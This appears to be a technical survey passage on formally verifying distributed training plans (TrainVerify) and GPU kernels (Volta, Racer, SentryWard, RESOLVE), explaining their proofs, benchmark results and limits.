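In each training step, the forward pass computes the loss, which measures the model's error. The backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, and the optimiser uses the gradients to update the weights. Large training runs usually divide this work in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives groups of GPUs different training examples. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices, as in the earlier two-device product. Pipeline parallelism gives groups of GPUs different layers and sends the examples through them in small portions called micro-batches.

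Lu and colleagues searched the commit logs and GitHub issues of three training frameworks for bugs specific to parallel training:

| Cause | Megatron-LM | DeepSpeed | nnScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or tensor divided wrongly | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Communication | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Scheduling | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 26 | 28 | 25 |

The columns add up to more than the totals because some bugs have several causes.

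One Megatron-LM bug took users and developers months of discussion to diagnose. The framework can split each text among $c$ GPUs, and its code multiplied the loss by $c$ to offset a later division by $c$. But if the user chose to average the loss over tokens, that later step divided by the number of tokens instead. The factor $c$ therefore remained, making the gradients $c$ times too large. All the tensor shapes were correct, and training continued without an error message.

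### Parallelization equivalence

A training plan is "parallelization equivalent" to its reference graph if every reference tensor $t$ can be recovered from its pieces $t_1, \dots, t_k$ on the devices:

$$t(x) = t_1(x) \oplus \dots \oplus t_k(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining the pieces, adding them, or taking any one of them if every device should hold a full copy. The plan fixes the choice for each tensor in advance. Entangle instead searches for a suitable relation, so it can accept a plan that leaves an addition undone. The definition also covers a whole training step, including every micro-batch, the backward pass, the optimiser and metrics such as the overall size of the gradient.

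Suppose GPUs 0 and 1 process one half of the examples and GPUs 2 and 3 process the other half. Within each pair, each GPU computes part of a sum. If the four GPUs hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 for one entry, the first pair should end up with 3 and the second with 7. If the code puts all four GPUs in one communication group, every GPU receives 10. The shapes are correct, but the plan doesn't satisfy the equation.

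To check such equations, TrainVerify needs graphs of the complete training step. PyTorch's tracing records only the forward pass, so TrainVerify adds the rest. It then turns every tensor element into a variable over the real numbers and runs both graphs symbolically. Lu and colleagues had to rewrite 40 operators to accept variables, which took 32 hours and 500 lines of code. An error in a rewritten operator could invalidate a proof.

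TrainVerify also needs a record of how the pieces of each tensor fit together, which Lu and colleagues call the tensor's lineage. For each piece, the lineage records which slice of the reference tensor it covers and whether other pieces must be added to it. nnScaler has most of this information while dividing the model but normally discards it afterwards. TrainVerify keeps it and fills some gaps. For example, nnScaler numbers the rows of each micro-batch from zero, so TrainVerify shifts these numbers to match the rows' positions in the full batch.

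A wrong record for a tensor inside the model normally makes the check fail, because TrainVerify must prove each relation before relying on it. Wrong records for the model's inputs or final outputs are more dangerous, because the equivalence claim uses those records as its input and output maps.

### Why proved stages compose

Symbolic expressions grow with every layer, and in a deep model the expression for even a single output element can exhaust the solver's memory. TrainVerify therefore divides the graphs into stages at the reference tensors that have a lineage. It goes through the reference graph in order and traces back from each such tensor to the nearest earlier tensors with a lineage. The operators in between form a stage, and the lineage identifies the matching part of the deployed graph.

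For example, let the first stage compute $h$ from $x$ and the second compute $y$ from $h$. In the deployed graph, two devices hold the halves $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first proof shows that $h_1$ stacked on $h_2$ equals $h$. The second proof uses new variables, assumes only this relation, and shows that the devices' results combine to $y$. It holds for every $h$, including the one the first stage produces. By induction, the same argument covers any number of stages.

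TrainVerify can check the stages in parallel. Once it starts the proof for one stage, it provisionally adds the stage's conclusion to a list of known relations that later stages can use. If any proof fails, the whole check fails. Each stage uses only relations from earlier in the graph, so the reasoning isn't circular.

Dividing the proof this way can cause false alarms. Suppose the first stage ends with ReLU, the reference then takes the absolute value of $h$, and the deployed graph skips that step. The two graphs are equivalent because ReLU never returns a negative number. But the second stage's proof treats $h$ as arbitrary, so the solver reports $h = -1$ as a counterexample. This is unlikely to matter much for TrainVerify, since plans that only divide the work keep the reference's operators.

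### Why a small tensor can stand for a large one

A single stage can still contain millions of variables. Most of this is repetition, since a matrix product applies one formula to every output element. Many operators have the form

$$y[i] = \theta\big(x[\tau_1(i)],\, \dots,\, x[\tau_k(i)]\big).$$

The formula $\theta$ is the same for every output position $i$, and the index maps $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_k$ give the input positions that $\theta$ uses to compute the output at $i$. Lu and colleagues require these maps to be affine, which in one dimension means $\tau(i) = mi + b$.

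Two values determine such a map. If an operator reads position 5 for output 0 and position 8 for output 1, it must read position $3i + 5$ for output $i$. For an output with several axes, the proof uses all positions whose coordinates are 0 or 1. A matrix has four such positions: $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

Suppose the solver has shown that the reference $f$ and the deployed graph $g$ agree at these positions for every input. The proof that they agree everywhere has three steps:

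1. Since $f$ and $g$ agree at the first position for every input, they use the same formula, apart from the order of its arguments.
2. Since they agree at the other positions too, their index maps match in the same order, and affine maps that match there match everywhere.
3. The same formula applied to the same elements gives the same result at every position.

Operators that reduce a tensor to one number, such as a sum, need a separate argument by induction. If two such operators agree on every pair of numbers, they agree on any longer list, because each further number is combined with the result so far.

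TrainVerify chooses the small sizes by minimising the total number of tensor elements under several constraints. Multiplied matrices must still have matching inner dimensions, a reshape must preserve the number of elements, and the pieces on the devices must still make up the reference tensor. A matrix product must also keep at least two terms in each sum, or the addition would disappear. For example, if a plan splits an inner dimension of 16,384 across eight devices, the dimension can shrink to 16, which leaves two terms per device. Multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices takes 4.4 trillion scalar multiplications, compared with 4,096 for two 16 × 16 matrices.

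### A plan that fails only beyond a certain index

A reference might double each of 4,096 numbers while a faulty plan doubles the first 1,000 and triples the rest. On a two-element input, both return $(2x_0, 2x_1)$, so the solver finds no difference. At full size, their outputs differ from index 1,000 onwards.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes one formula for all positions and this plan has two. A plan that always doubles but reads the wrong element after position 999 would violate the assumption that the index maps are affine. A plan that adds only the first two numbers of any list agrees with a sum for lists of length two, but it violates the assumption that the operator combines all its inputs.

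The solver doesn't check these assumptions, which hold because TrainVerify accepts a limited set of operators, each with hand-written size rules. A matrix product or an addition cannot contain a hidden threshold at position 1,000. If the plan instead slices the tensor there and treats the two parts differently, both parts remain in the reduced graph, so the solver checks the tripled elements. The theorem excludes slicing and joining, so its argument has to be applied to each part separately. The main risk is a custom operator with a threshold inside it, because whoever adds it has to keep the tensor large enough to cross that threshold.

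Reshapes need similar care. Lu and colleagues let some axes, such as the batch, shrink below two elements because operators do not compute across them. But a wrong reshape can mix such an axis with another, as in the layout bug in Amazon's framework that mixed two texts. With only one text, the faulty and corrected code both return $(a_1, a_2, a_3)$, so the reduced graph would need at least two texts to expose the error.

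### Masks, embeddings and top-k

Some operators in language models don't fit the theorem's form, so TrainVerify treats them separately.

A causal mask lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens, so the formula changes from row to row. TrainVerify keeps at least two tokens, the smallest number that shows the mask's triangular pattern and so distinguishes a causal mask from no mask. However, a mask that also hid tokens more than 4,096 positions back would look the same at this size.

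An embedding looks up a vector for each token, which requires an actual row number instead of a variable. TrainVerify gives every token in the small text a different number and makes the vectors symbolic. Lu and colleagues argue that this loses no generality, because the vectors can take any values, including equal ones. That argument works for the forward pass, but in the backward pass a token that occurs twice receives the sum of two gradients. A text without repeated tokens never triggers this addition, so an error in it could apparently go unnoticed.

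The top-k operator chooses the experts with the highest scores, but symbolic scores have no fixed order. TrainVerify uses a rule to check the scores entering the operator, then replaces the operator with a matrix that marks the chosen experts. This avoids checking every possible combination of experts, but does not reduce the number of experts.

### Results on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Lu and colleagues checked plans for six models on one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 TB of memory. The solvers did not need any of the GPUs in the plans.

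| Model | Layers | GPUs in the plan | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 8,192 | 8 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 27 | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 60 | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 61 | 2,048 | 9 hours |

The plan for the largest DeepSeek model only approximates the one its developers used, because nnScaler could not express their combination of parallel methods. An earlier version of TrainVerify took 47 hours for Llama 3 405B, which probably explains why Zulkifli and colleagues wrote that the tool takes days.

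To test bug detection, the researchers selected 14 bugs from their survey and recreated them in nnScaler or in its plans for Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs. TrainVerify found all 14, each in under a minute. It caught four before any proof began, two as broken dependencies and two as shape mismatches, and the other ten during the stage checks. For each failure, TrainVerify gives concrete values and the relation they violate. All 14 bugs were of kinds that TrainVerify is designed to catch, so the result is not a detection rate for training bugs in general.

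TrainVerify also revealed three new kinds of faults in nnScaler, and nnScaler's developers confirmed them. The first would produce wrong results because some plans divided a text among devices without dividing the table that encodes token positions, so each device treated its part as the beginning of a text. The other two had not yet caused wrong results. In one, several operators wrote to the same tensor but happened to write equal values. In the other, the backward graph used tensors that no operator had produced, although the generated code didn't contain this error.

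### What drives the cost

Batch size, text length, layer width and the number of attention heads had almost no effect on running time, because the reduced sizes depend on how the plan divides the tensors. Running time grew linearly with the number of layers. It also grew roughly linearly with the number of micro-batches and the degrees of data and tensor parallelism, since each adds copies of tensors to the graph. Increasing pipeline parallelism added comparatively little time.

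The number of GPUs alone is a poor predictor of verification time. The plans for Llama 3 8B and 70B both use 512 GPUs, but the 70B plan took 12 times as long to verify. It has more layers, 32 micro-batches instead of one, and tensor parallelism, which the 8B plan doesn't use.

At high degrees of parallelism, the solver becomes the bottleneck. The number of variables can grow with the square of the degree. One likely reason is that a dimension split into $k$ pieces must keep at least $k$ elements, so a matrix split along both dimensions must keep at least $k^2$ elements. For the largest DeepSeek model, the solver took 69 seconds per stage on average, while preparing a stage took much less than one second. Memory also limited the machine to 10 solvers at a time instead of 30.

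Unlike Scalify, TrainVerify checks every layer, even if they all look alike, because some plans divide different layers in different ways. The eight-hour check is short compared with the weeks that such a training run takes, but developers have to repeat it whenever they change the plan.

### Limits of the proof

The proof uses real arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding. It also assumes that kernels and communication libraries do what their definitions state. It does not cover errors in buffer management either, such as an optimiser updating the 16-bit copy of a weight but not the 32-bit one. The prototype supports only the first of the three stages of ZeRO, a method that saves memory by dividing the optimiser's data among GPUs.

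Some plans are deliberate approximations. For example, a plan may let each token use only experts on certain machines to reduce communication. The user can replace this step with its exact version before the check. The proof then applies to the modified plan and does not show how much the approximation changes the results.

TrainVerify also depends heavily on nnScaler, which produces both graphs. The reference graph is nnScaler's single-GPU plan, so an error made when nnScaler first records the model can appear in both. nnScaler's graph also lacks some of the code that computes the gradient's size, so TrainVerify inserts an equivalent operator.

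Megatron-LM has no distributed plan to check because its developers write the parallel code by hand. Lu and colleagues suggest tracing the code to obtain a graph, then adding the lineage manually or with another tool. They expect XLA to take less work because its programs are already suitable graphs. Zulkifli and colleagues estimate that porting Scalify to Megatron-LM would take moderate effort.

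Even a perfect check of the plan would miss many training errors. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing system with which Amazon found 61 problems across three frameworks and five recent models. Of these, 32 were silent, but only six of the silent ones belonged to the group that includes errors in parallel layers. TrainVerify is meant to catch errors like one in that group. When eight GPUs shared each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the code added the same gradients across GPUs twice, so some weights received eight times the correct gradient.

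An equivalence check would miss other problems because they would be present in both graphs or arise before either runs. In training GLM-5.3-Flash, the loss ignored the token that ends a reply, so the model didn't learn to stop. In gpt-oss-20b, the loading code transposed a weight matrix in each of a layer's 32 experts, and the loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. No shape check failed because the matrices were square. A proof that holds for all weights also holds for the transposed ones. Wen and colleagues therefore compare training with references from outside the framework, such as the model's official release. These tests don't prove equivalence, but they can find errors in the reference graph itself.

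### From training plans to inference

TrainVerify checks training, whereas Scalify and Emerge check inference graphs. An inference engine's behavior also varies in ways that a fixed graph doesn't record. Depending on its load, the engine may process a request alone or with others, split a long prompt into parts, or reuse keys and values from an earlier request.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, present an engine with a proof that these choices don't affect the output. For a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random sampler receive bit-for-bit identical token scores. The proof relies on the cache invariant described earlier, with the engine's own computation from an empty cache as the reference. The kernels must also perform the same operations in the same order regardless of the batch, and a separate tool checks this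 with Z3.

However, the proof compares the engine only with itself. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine can satisfy their definition and still return scores that differ from the intended model's.

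## Checking GPU kernels for equivalence

A graph-level proof assumes that each operator's implementation matches its definition. But a kernel can read the wrong element, write past the end of a tensor or use a value before another thread has stored it. These errors don't appear in the graph, so a checker has to examine the kernel's instructions to find them.

### Threads, blocks and barriers

A GPU runs the same kernel in thousands of threads at once. Each thread uses its number to compute which elements to process. Threads form blocks, typically of 128 to 1,024 threads, and the blocks form a grid. The program that launches the kernel sets the number of blocks and threads.

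Each thread keeps its own values in registers. Threads in the same block exchange values through shared memory, which is small and fast. Every block can access the much larger global memory, which holds the input and output tensors. The hardware groups threads into warps of 32, and the order in which warps run can change between launches.

In a simple softmax kernel for two scores $x_0$ and $x_1$, thread 0 stores $e^{x_0}$ in shared memory and thread 1 stores $e^{x_1}$. Both threads then wait at a barrier, which no thread may pass until every thread in the block has reached it. After the barrier, each thread adds the two exponentials and divides its own by the sum.

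Without the barrier, thread 0 might read the second exponential before thread 1 has stored it. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which comes first. Trying every order is not feasible, since even two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

### Volta: one schedule that stands for all

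*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta reads PTX, so it doesn't matter which language the kernel came from or whether a person, a compiler or a language model wrote it.

Volta executes a kernel symbolically, running thread 0 until it reaches a barrier, then thread 1, and so on. Once every thread has arrived, they all continue. For each memory location, Volta records which threads have accessed it since they last synchronised. If the softmax kernel lacks its barrier, thread 0 reads the location of the second exponential, and thread 1 then writes to it, so Volta reports a race. If the remaining threads are all waiting at barriers that can never open, Volta reports a deadlock.

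A single schedule is enough because of a property called confluence. Swapping two consecutive steps by different threads changes nothing if they access different locations or both only read. If they access the same location and at least one of them writes, they race, and Volta reports an error. In a program without races, a series of harmless swaps can therefore turn any complete schedule into any other, so all schedules produce the same formulas.

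Driscoll and colleagues checked the proof of confluence in the proof assistant Agda. They also proved on paper that Volta's schedule reveals a race if any schedule contains one, and that every race it reports can happen. These theorems cover a small language that models the relevant parts of PTX, but not Volta's own code.

The argument requires that memory addresses and branches do not depend on tensor values. Tensor sizes and the number of threads must also be fixed. Many kernels for attention, convolution and matrix products meet these conditions. A kernel that selects the experts with the highest scores does not, because the result of each comparison determines what the kernel does next.

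### Two versions of softmax

For two scores, the kernel with the barrier gives this formula for the first output:

$$y_0 = \frac{e^{x_0}}{e^{x_0} + e^{x_1}}.$$

The online version starts with a running total of 1 for $x_0$ and rescales it when it reads $x_1$. With $M = \max(x_0, x_1)$, the total becomes $1 \cdot e^{x_0-M} + e^{x_1-M}$, so the first output is

$$y_0' = \frac{e^{x_0-M}}{e^{x_0-M} + e^{x_1-M}}.$$

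To compare the fractions, Volta multiplies each numerator by the other denominator. Both products expand to

$$e^{2x_0-M} + e^{x_0+x_1-M},$$

so the outputs are equal. With a third score, the formula also contains the maximum of the first two, but it cancels: $e^{x_0-M_1}\,e^{M_1-M_2} = e^{x_0-M_2}$.

If the online kernel did not rescale its running total, the total would be $1 + e^{x_1-M}$, and one product would contain $e^{x_0}$ where the other has $e^{2x_0-M}$. For the scores 0 and 1, the faulty kernel returns 0.18 instead of 0.27.

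Comparing terms in this way is a complete method for a whole class of formulas. Driscoll and colleagues consider sums of the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x)\,e^{h_i(x)},$$

where $p_i$ and $h_i$ are polynomials and the exponents $h_i$ are all different and have no constant term. They prove that such a sum is zero for every $x$ only if every $p_i$ is zero. With one variable, the argument has three steps:

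1. As $x$ grows, one of the exponents eventually exceeds all the others. Divide the whole sum by its exponential.
2. All the other terms now tend to zero, so the polynomial that remains must tend to zero as well. Only the zero polynomial does.
3. Remove that term and repeat the argument for the rest.

When there are several variables, the proof considers only a random line through the origin, which leaves one variable. Volta can therefore decide whether two formulas are equal by subtracting one from the other, collecting the terms with the same exponent and checking whether every coefficient is zero.

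The theorem covers addition, multiplication and exponentials, but not the maximum. In the softmax example, Volta can treat $M$ as another variable. Any equality it proves this way is correct, but it could miss one that holds only because $M$ is the larger score. The theorem also excludes exponentials inside exponentials, such as a softmax of a softmax.

General-purpose solvers have trouble with these formulas. Z3 could not verify a single output element of three FlashAttention kernels, which use online softmax, even when given the rule $e^xe^y = e^{x+y}$. Volta checked all the outputs of one attention head, with 16 queries and 512 keys, in under three minutes. It also verified a convolution kernel that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds and that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's.

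Volta rejected the last three of the seven kernels in a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial on summing numbers. These three have data races because they rely on the threads in a warp running in lockstep, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees. Volta found each race in about a millisecond.

However, Volta compares only the first block of one kernel with the first block of the other and assumes that the remaining blocks behave alike. It can't compare kernels that divide the output differently among their blocks, and it doesn't support square roots, which many normalisation layers need.

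### Racer: comparing whole launches

*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) removes several of these restrictions. Its tool, Racer, symbolically executes every thread of every block and compares the complete output tensors. It also handles programs that launch several kernels in a row, such as a long matrix product that stores partial sums in global memory in one launch and adds them up in a second.

In Racer, an epoch is the interval between two block-wide barriers. If two threads access the same shared memory location in the same epoch and at least one writes to it, Racer reports a conflict unless something else orders the accesses. It tracks conflicts between blocks separately, because threads in different blocks can't wait for each other at an ordinary barrier. Some kernels start a copy and continue while the hardware carries it out. Racer makes the copied data available only once the kernel has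 waited for the copy to finish.

Threads can also add to the same location through atomic operations, which the hardware never interrupts halfway. The order of these additions doesn't matter in arithmetic on real numbers, so Racer collects them and adds them together at the next barrier or at the end of the launch. If a thread uses the old value that an atomic operation returns, the order could matter, so Racer doesn't execute the kernel.

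A bug in vLLM illustrates the comparison. Rotary embeddings encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. The GPT-J model pairs neighbouring numbers, but vLLM used a kernel that pairs the first half of the list with the second. For a list of four numbers, the first outputs are

- reference: $c_0x_0 - s_0x_1$
- vLLM: $c_0x_0 - s_0x_2$

where $c_0$ and $s_0$ are a cosine and a sine from a table. Racer subtracts the formulas and gets $s_0(x_1 - x_2)$. It then has to decide whether this is zero for every input, for which it uses up to three methods:

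1. A computer algebra system tries to simplify the difference to zero. If it succeeds, the outputs are equal.
2. If this is inconclusive, Racer substitutes specific numbers and calculates with exact fractions, or with guaranteed upper and lower bounds for functions such as the exponential. Here, $s_0 = 1$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ give a difference of 1, which proves that the kernels differ. A result of zero would prove nothing.
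3. If the difference is still undecided, Z3 searches for an input that separates the two formulas, or for a proof that none exists.

The verdict is "equivalent" only if Racer has proved every output element equal. A concrete counterexample makes it "inequivalent", and anything else is "unknown".

An output tensor can have thousands of elements, but many of their proofs are the same except for variable names. Suppose Racer has proved that two programs' formulas for the top-left element of a matrix product are equivalent. If replacing the first row of $A$ with the second turns both formulas into the programs' formulas for the element below, the same proof applies to that element. In one linear-attention kernel, 16 proofs covered 8,192 output elements. The check took 71 seconds, whereas proving each element separately exceeded the 10-minute limit.

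This is safer than shrinking the tensors as TrainVerify does, because Racer still computes the formula for every element. For example, the earlier plan doubles the first 1,000 numbers and triples the rest. At index 1,000, renaming the variable in $2x_0$ gives $2x_{1000}$, which doesn't match the kernel's $3x_{1000}$, so Racer can't reuse the proof and finds the error. But Racer has to execute every thread, which took about 28 of the 30 seconds in an average check at the largest sizes in one experiment.

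Racer also relies on recognising standard library routines. A compiler turns a logarithm into a long sequence of bit operations and a polynomial, which is not exactly a logarithm over the real numbers. Racer replaces each sequence it recognises with $\log(x)$, so the proof ignores the routine's approximation error.

### Results on 2,408 kernels

Vu and Tan collected 2,408 production kernels from 41 sources. Racer proved 1,698 of them (70.5%) equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration they tried and found no sign of a bug in the other configurations. It rejected 499 kernels (20.7%), for example because an address depended on tensor values or the kernel used an unsupported instruction. Another 197 (8.2%) needed further investigation, and the remaining 14 only timed out.

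The strength of an "equivalent" verdict depends on the reference. Some references were independent implementations, and a language model drafted others. In some cases, Vu and Tan compared a kernel with itself under different settings, which can't reveal an error that occurs under both.

The study found 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them new. Maintainers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones. Racer found 76 of the 82 automatically, and the researchers found the other six by inspecting kernels with an "unknown" verdict.

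### What differential testing misses

All these libraries are in use, and their developers normally rely on differential testing. They run the kernel and a trusted reference on random inputs and accept the kernel if the outputs agree within a tolerance. The bugs show four ways this testing can fail.

Some bugs appear only for particular input values. Hardshrink should return zero for every input between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, including the endpoints. The version in the attorch library leaves the endpoints unchanged, so for $\lambda = 0.5$ it returns 0.5 for an input of 0.5. Random tests almost never include this exact value, but Z3 can search for it directly.

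A result can also depend on something that the tests don't vary, such as the previous contents of memory. A kernel in Triton-distributed adds partial sums to an output location without setting it to zero first. It returns the sum plus the location's previous value $c$, so a test misses the bug if $c$ happens to be zero. Racer gives uninitialised memory its own variable, so $c$ appears in the formula.

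In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) found two AI-written kernels that did nothing and still passed KernelBench's tests. They blame the tests' tolerance, but it seems more likely that the output buffer still held the correct result from an earlier run of the reference implementation.

In other cases, the output is correct but the kernel overwrites memory outside the output tensor. A kernel in the flash-linear-attention library processes 4,096 elements per block and doesn't check where the tensor ends. For a tensor of 64 elements, it writes the correct 64 values and then overwrites the next 4,032 memory locations. A test that compares only the output tensor doesn't detect this error.

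Finally, the tolerance can hide a wrong formula. Instance normalisation, an operation common in image networks, stores $r = 1/\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}$, where $v$ is the variance and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover the variance, a program should compute $1/r^2 - \varepsilon$. FlagGems, a library of Triton kernels, added $\varepsilon$ instead:

$$\frac{1}{r^2} + \varepsilon = v + 2\varepsilon.$$

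With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and a variance of 1, the kernel gets 1.00002, which looks like rounding error. A tighter tolerance might catch this, but it would also reject correct kernels that add numbers in a different order. In exact arithmetic the difference is $2\varepsilon$ for every input, so an exact comparison detects it without a tolerance.

Vu and Tan warn that such errors can build up over millions of training steps. That seems unlikely for this bug, because the kernel uses the variance to update a running average, where a constant error of $2\varepsilon$ doesn't grow. The error matters most when the true variance is close to $\varepsilon$.

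Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, found similar failures in another collection. They found bugs in 600 (8.6%) of 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed KernelBench's tests. Many of the programs were near-copies of each other, so this is not a reliable error rate for AI-written kernels in general.

In one example, a later operator hides a large error. A kernel should add up 64 numbers, but a wrong loop bound makes it add only 32. The program then applies the GELU activation function, which returns almost zero for strongly negative inputs. With KernelBench's random inputs, even the partial sum was between about $-10$ and $-4$, so both versions returned almost zero. Across 400,000 simulated outputs, they never differed by more than 0.0005, well within the tolerance of 0.01. Positive sums could expose the error. For example, a partial sum of 3 and a full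 sum of 6 would give outputs of about 3 and 6.

The tool Dirigo checks one output element at a time for all inputs, instead of checking all outputs for one input. It found 226 bugs this way, 218 of them in the first element it checked. This makes it a fast way to find bugs, but a proof has to cover every output element. Dirigo completed such proofs for 1,646 programs.

### Comparing the methods

Vu and Tan also asked which of their 82 bugs other methods could find. They considered an ideal differential tester that has an independent reference, runs the kernel in a configuration that triggers the bug, and tries every possible input. They also ran two real tools, Volta and NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which monitors a running kernel for memory and synchronisation errors.

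| Why tests miss the bug | Bugs | Ideal testing | compute-sanitizer | Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only special values trigger it | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| It depends on memory contents or settings that tests do not vary | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| It writes outside the checked output | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| The error is within the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other reasons | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

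The figures for ideal testing come from the researchers' judgement of each bug, since nobody can run such a test. Forty of these bugs could have been found without an exhaustive search. Existing tests missed them because the tests skipped the relevant code, repeated its faulty logic or didn't compare the results. Better ordinary tests could therefore have caught almost half of all the bugs.

The comparison includes only bugs that Racer helped to find, so it favours Racer and can't show how many bugs Racer missed. Volta scored low mainly because it stopped at an unsupported instruction in 41 cases.

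### SentryWard: warps with different jobs

The newest GPUs have separate units that copy data and multiply matrices while the threads continue with other work. Fast kernels use these units through warp specialisation, in which one warp requests tiles of data while another starts multiplications on the tiles that have arrived. These kernels need more flexible barriers, called mbarriers. An mbarrier counts how many threads have yet to arrive and how much data is still missing. When both counts reach zero, it opens and resets for the next round.

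This can fail in a way that an ordinary barrier can't. Suppose a warp has to load tiles $A$ and $B$, with 8,192 numbers each. It should announce all 16,384 numbers before starting the copies. A faulty kernel might announce $A$, start copying it and then announce $B$. If the copy of $A$ finishes before the second announcement, both counts are zero and the mbarrier opens too early. The other warp then multiplies $A$ by a tile that hasn't arrived. If the second announcement comes in time, the result is correct.

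*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam et al., 2026) extends equivalence checking to these kernels. The tool simulates the kernel once and records which round of each barrier every update belongs to. It then checks whether another schedule could put an update in a different round. In the example, it finds that announcing $A$ and finishing its copy are enough to bring both counts to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that, in their model of PTX, this check accepts a kernel exactly when every schedule produces the same rounds without a barrier error.

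If the kernel passes, SentryWard builds a graph of which events must happen before which others. Two conflicting memory accesses are safe only if a path in the graph connects them. In a kernel without races, every read returns the same value in every schedule, so SentryWard can work out a formula for each output and compare it with a PyTorch reference.

SentryWard was tested on 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers. It verified 105, with a median time of 15 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors. It didn't support 17, whose branches or loops depended on data, and ran out of resources on one. It couldn't prove the remaining two equivalent to their references, and manual inspection confirmed that they were wrong for some permitted inputs.

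One flagged kernel came from FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels. It reused a buffer before other threads had finished reading it, but it passed all 1,534 of its tests. When the researchers added a short delay before the last read, 637 tests gave wrong results. With an extra barrier, all the tests passed despite the delay.

A flagged kernel can still give correct results in practice. The source code of one kernel in NVIDIA's CUTLASS library allowed a thread to release memory before it had finished reading from it. A recent version of NVIDIA's compiler already inserts the missing wait, so adding it to the source didn't change the compiled program. But the compiler isn't required to insert the wait, and the original kernel could give wrong results if the compiler stopped doing so.

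SentryWard assumes that each write is visible to all threads as soon as it happens. A real GPU may need an extra instruction, called a fence, to guarantee this, and SentryWard doesn't check for missing fences.

### Kernels that the checkers cannot handle

Each GPU generation adds instructions that a checker can't handle until somebody models them. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes et al., 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to translate Triton kernels directly into PTX, and some ran up to 3.3 times as fast as the Triton compiler's output. The model used more than 100 PTX instruction variants that the compiler's output doesn't contain. Restricting it to instructions that the Volta checker supported removed the speed advantage, so the researchers extended Volta to the newest GPUs. Proving that the extension is sound remains difficult.

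Vedadi Gargary and colleagues combine tests with proofs to avoid modelling every new instruction. Their tool, RESOLVE, first runs the compiled kernel repeatedly with random delays to check whether its output changes. An AI agent then rewrites the kernel with as little parallelism as possible, and RESOLVE accepts the rewrite only if it returns the same bits as the original in every test. Agents next translate the simpler kernels into a language for verified GPU code, and RESOLVE applies the same test to the translations. Finally, the agents prove that the kernel and its reference meet the same specification. The proof covers all inputs, but only tests connect the translated code to the original kernel.

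The delay test takes little compute but misses some faults. The researchers made 143 faulty versions of working kernels by removing or weakening synchronisation, or by making threads write to the same location. RESOLVE caught 92 of these, 90 of them without any added delay. Of the 51 it missed, 28 contained a race that didn't affect the final output, and three had the fault in code that never runs. In the other 20, the race was between threads of the same warp, which the tool can't delay separately.

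A checker that uses real arithmetic also rejects deliberate approximations. One of the AI-written kernels in the RESOLVE study replaced the exponential in a sigmoid with a polynomial. Over the real numbers this is a different function, so no equivalence proof exists, even if the approximation is accurate enough. Checking its accuracy requires an error bound. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) presents a stricter checker, which compares the order of operations in two compiled kernels to decide whether they return identical bits. It would reject many harmless reorderings that Volta and Racer accept.

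### One shape and one launch setting at a time

Volta, Racer and SentryWard need fixed tensor shapes and a fixed number of blocks and threads. Their verdicts cover every value the tensors can contain, but only for that configuration.

The faulty kernel in flash-linear-attention shows that a proof of equivalence for one tensor size may not hold for another. A tensor of 4,096 elements fills one block exactly, so the missing bounds check does no harm and a checker could correctly prove the kernel equivalent to its reference. With 4,097 elements, the kernel needs a second block, which writes 4,095 values past the end of the tensor.

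A change that is safe in one configuration can also be unsafe in another. Wu and colleagues used SentryWard to delete barriers and waits that a kernel didn't need in the configuration they checked. They succeeded in 83 of 95 kernels, where the largest speedup was 15% and the median was 1%. But at another tensor size, a kernel's loops may run more iterations and reuse a buffer that a deleted barrier protected.

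Checking every configuration is feasible if a system uses only a few fixed shapes. If the shape depends on the length of a user's text, developers can pad each text to one of the checked lengths or use a trusted kernel for all other lengths. The program that chooses the kernel must then ensure that the checked kernel runs only on checked shapes, because the proof doesn't prevent anyone from launching it with a different one.

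## Compilers and kernels proved correct in proof assistants

Each run of the kernel checkers covers one kernel at one size, and users have to trust the checkers' own code. With a proof assistant, a compiler's developers can instead prove a theorem about every program the compiler accepts.

Such a theorem is called semantic preservation. For a tensor compiler, it has roughly this form: for every accepted program $e$ and every tensor $t$,

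$$\text{if } e \text{ evaluates to } t, \text{ then running } \text{compile}(e) \text{ ends with } t \text{ in the output array.}$$

The source and compiled programs both need precisely defined behavior. One set of rules defines what tensor a source program evaluates to, and another defines how each instruction of the compiled program changes memory.

### ATL: a tensor compiler with proved optimisations

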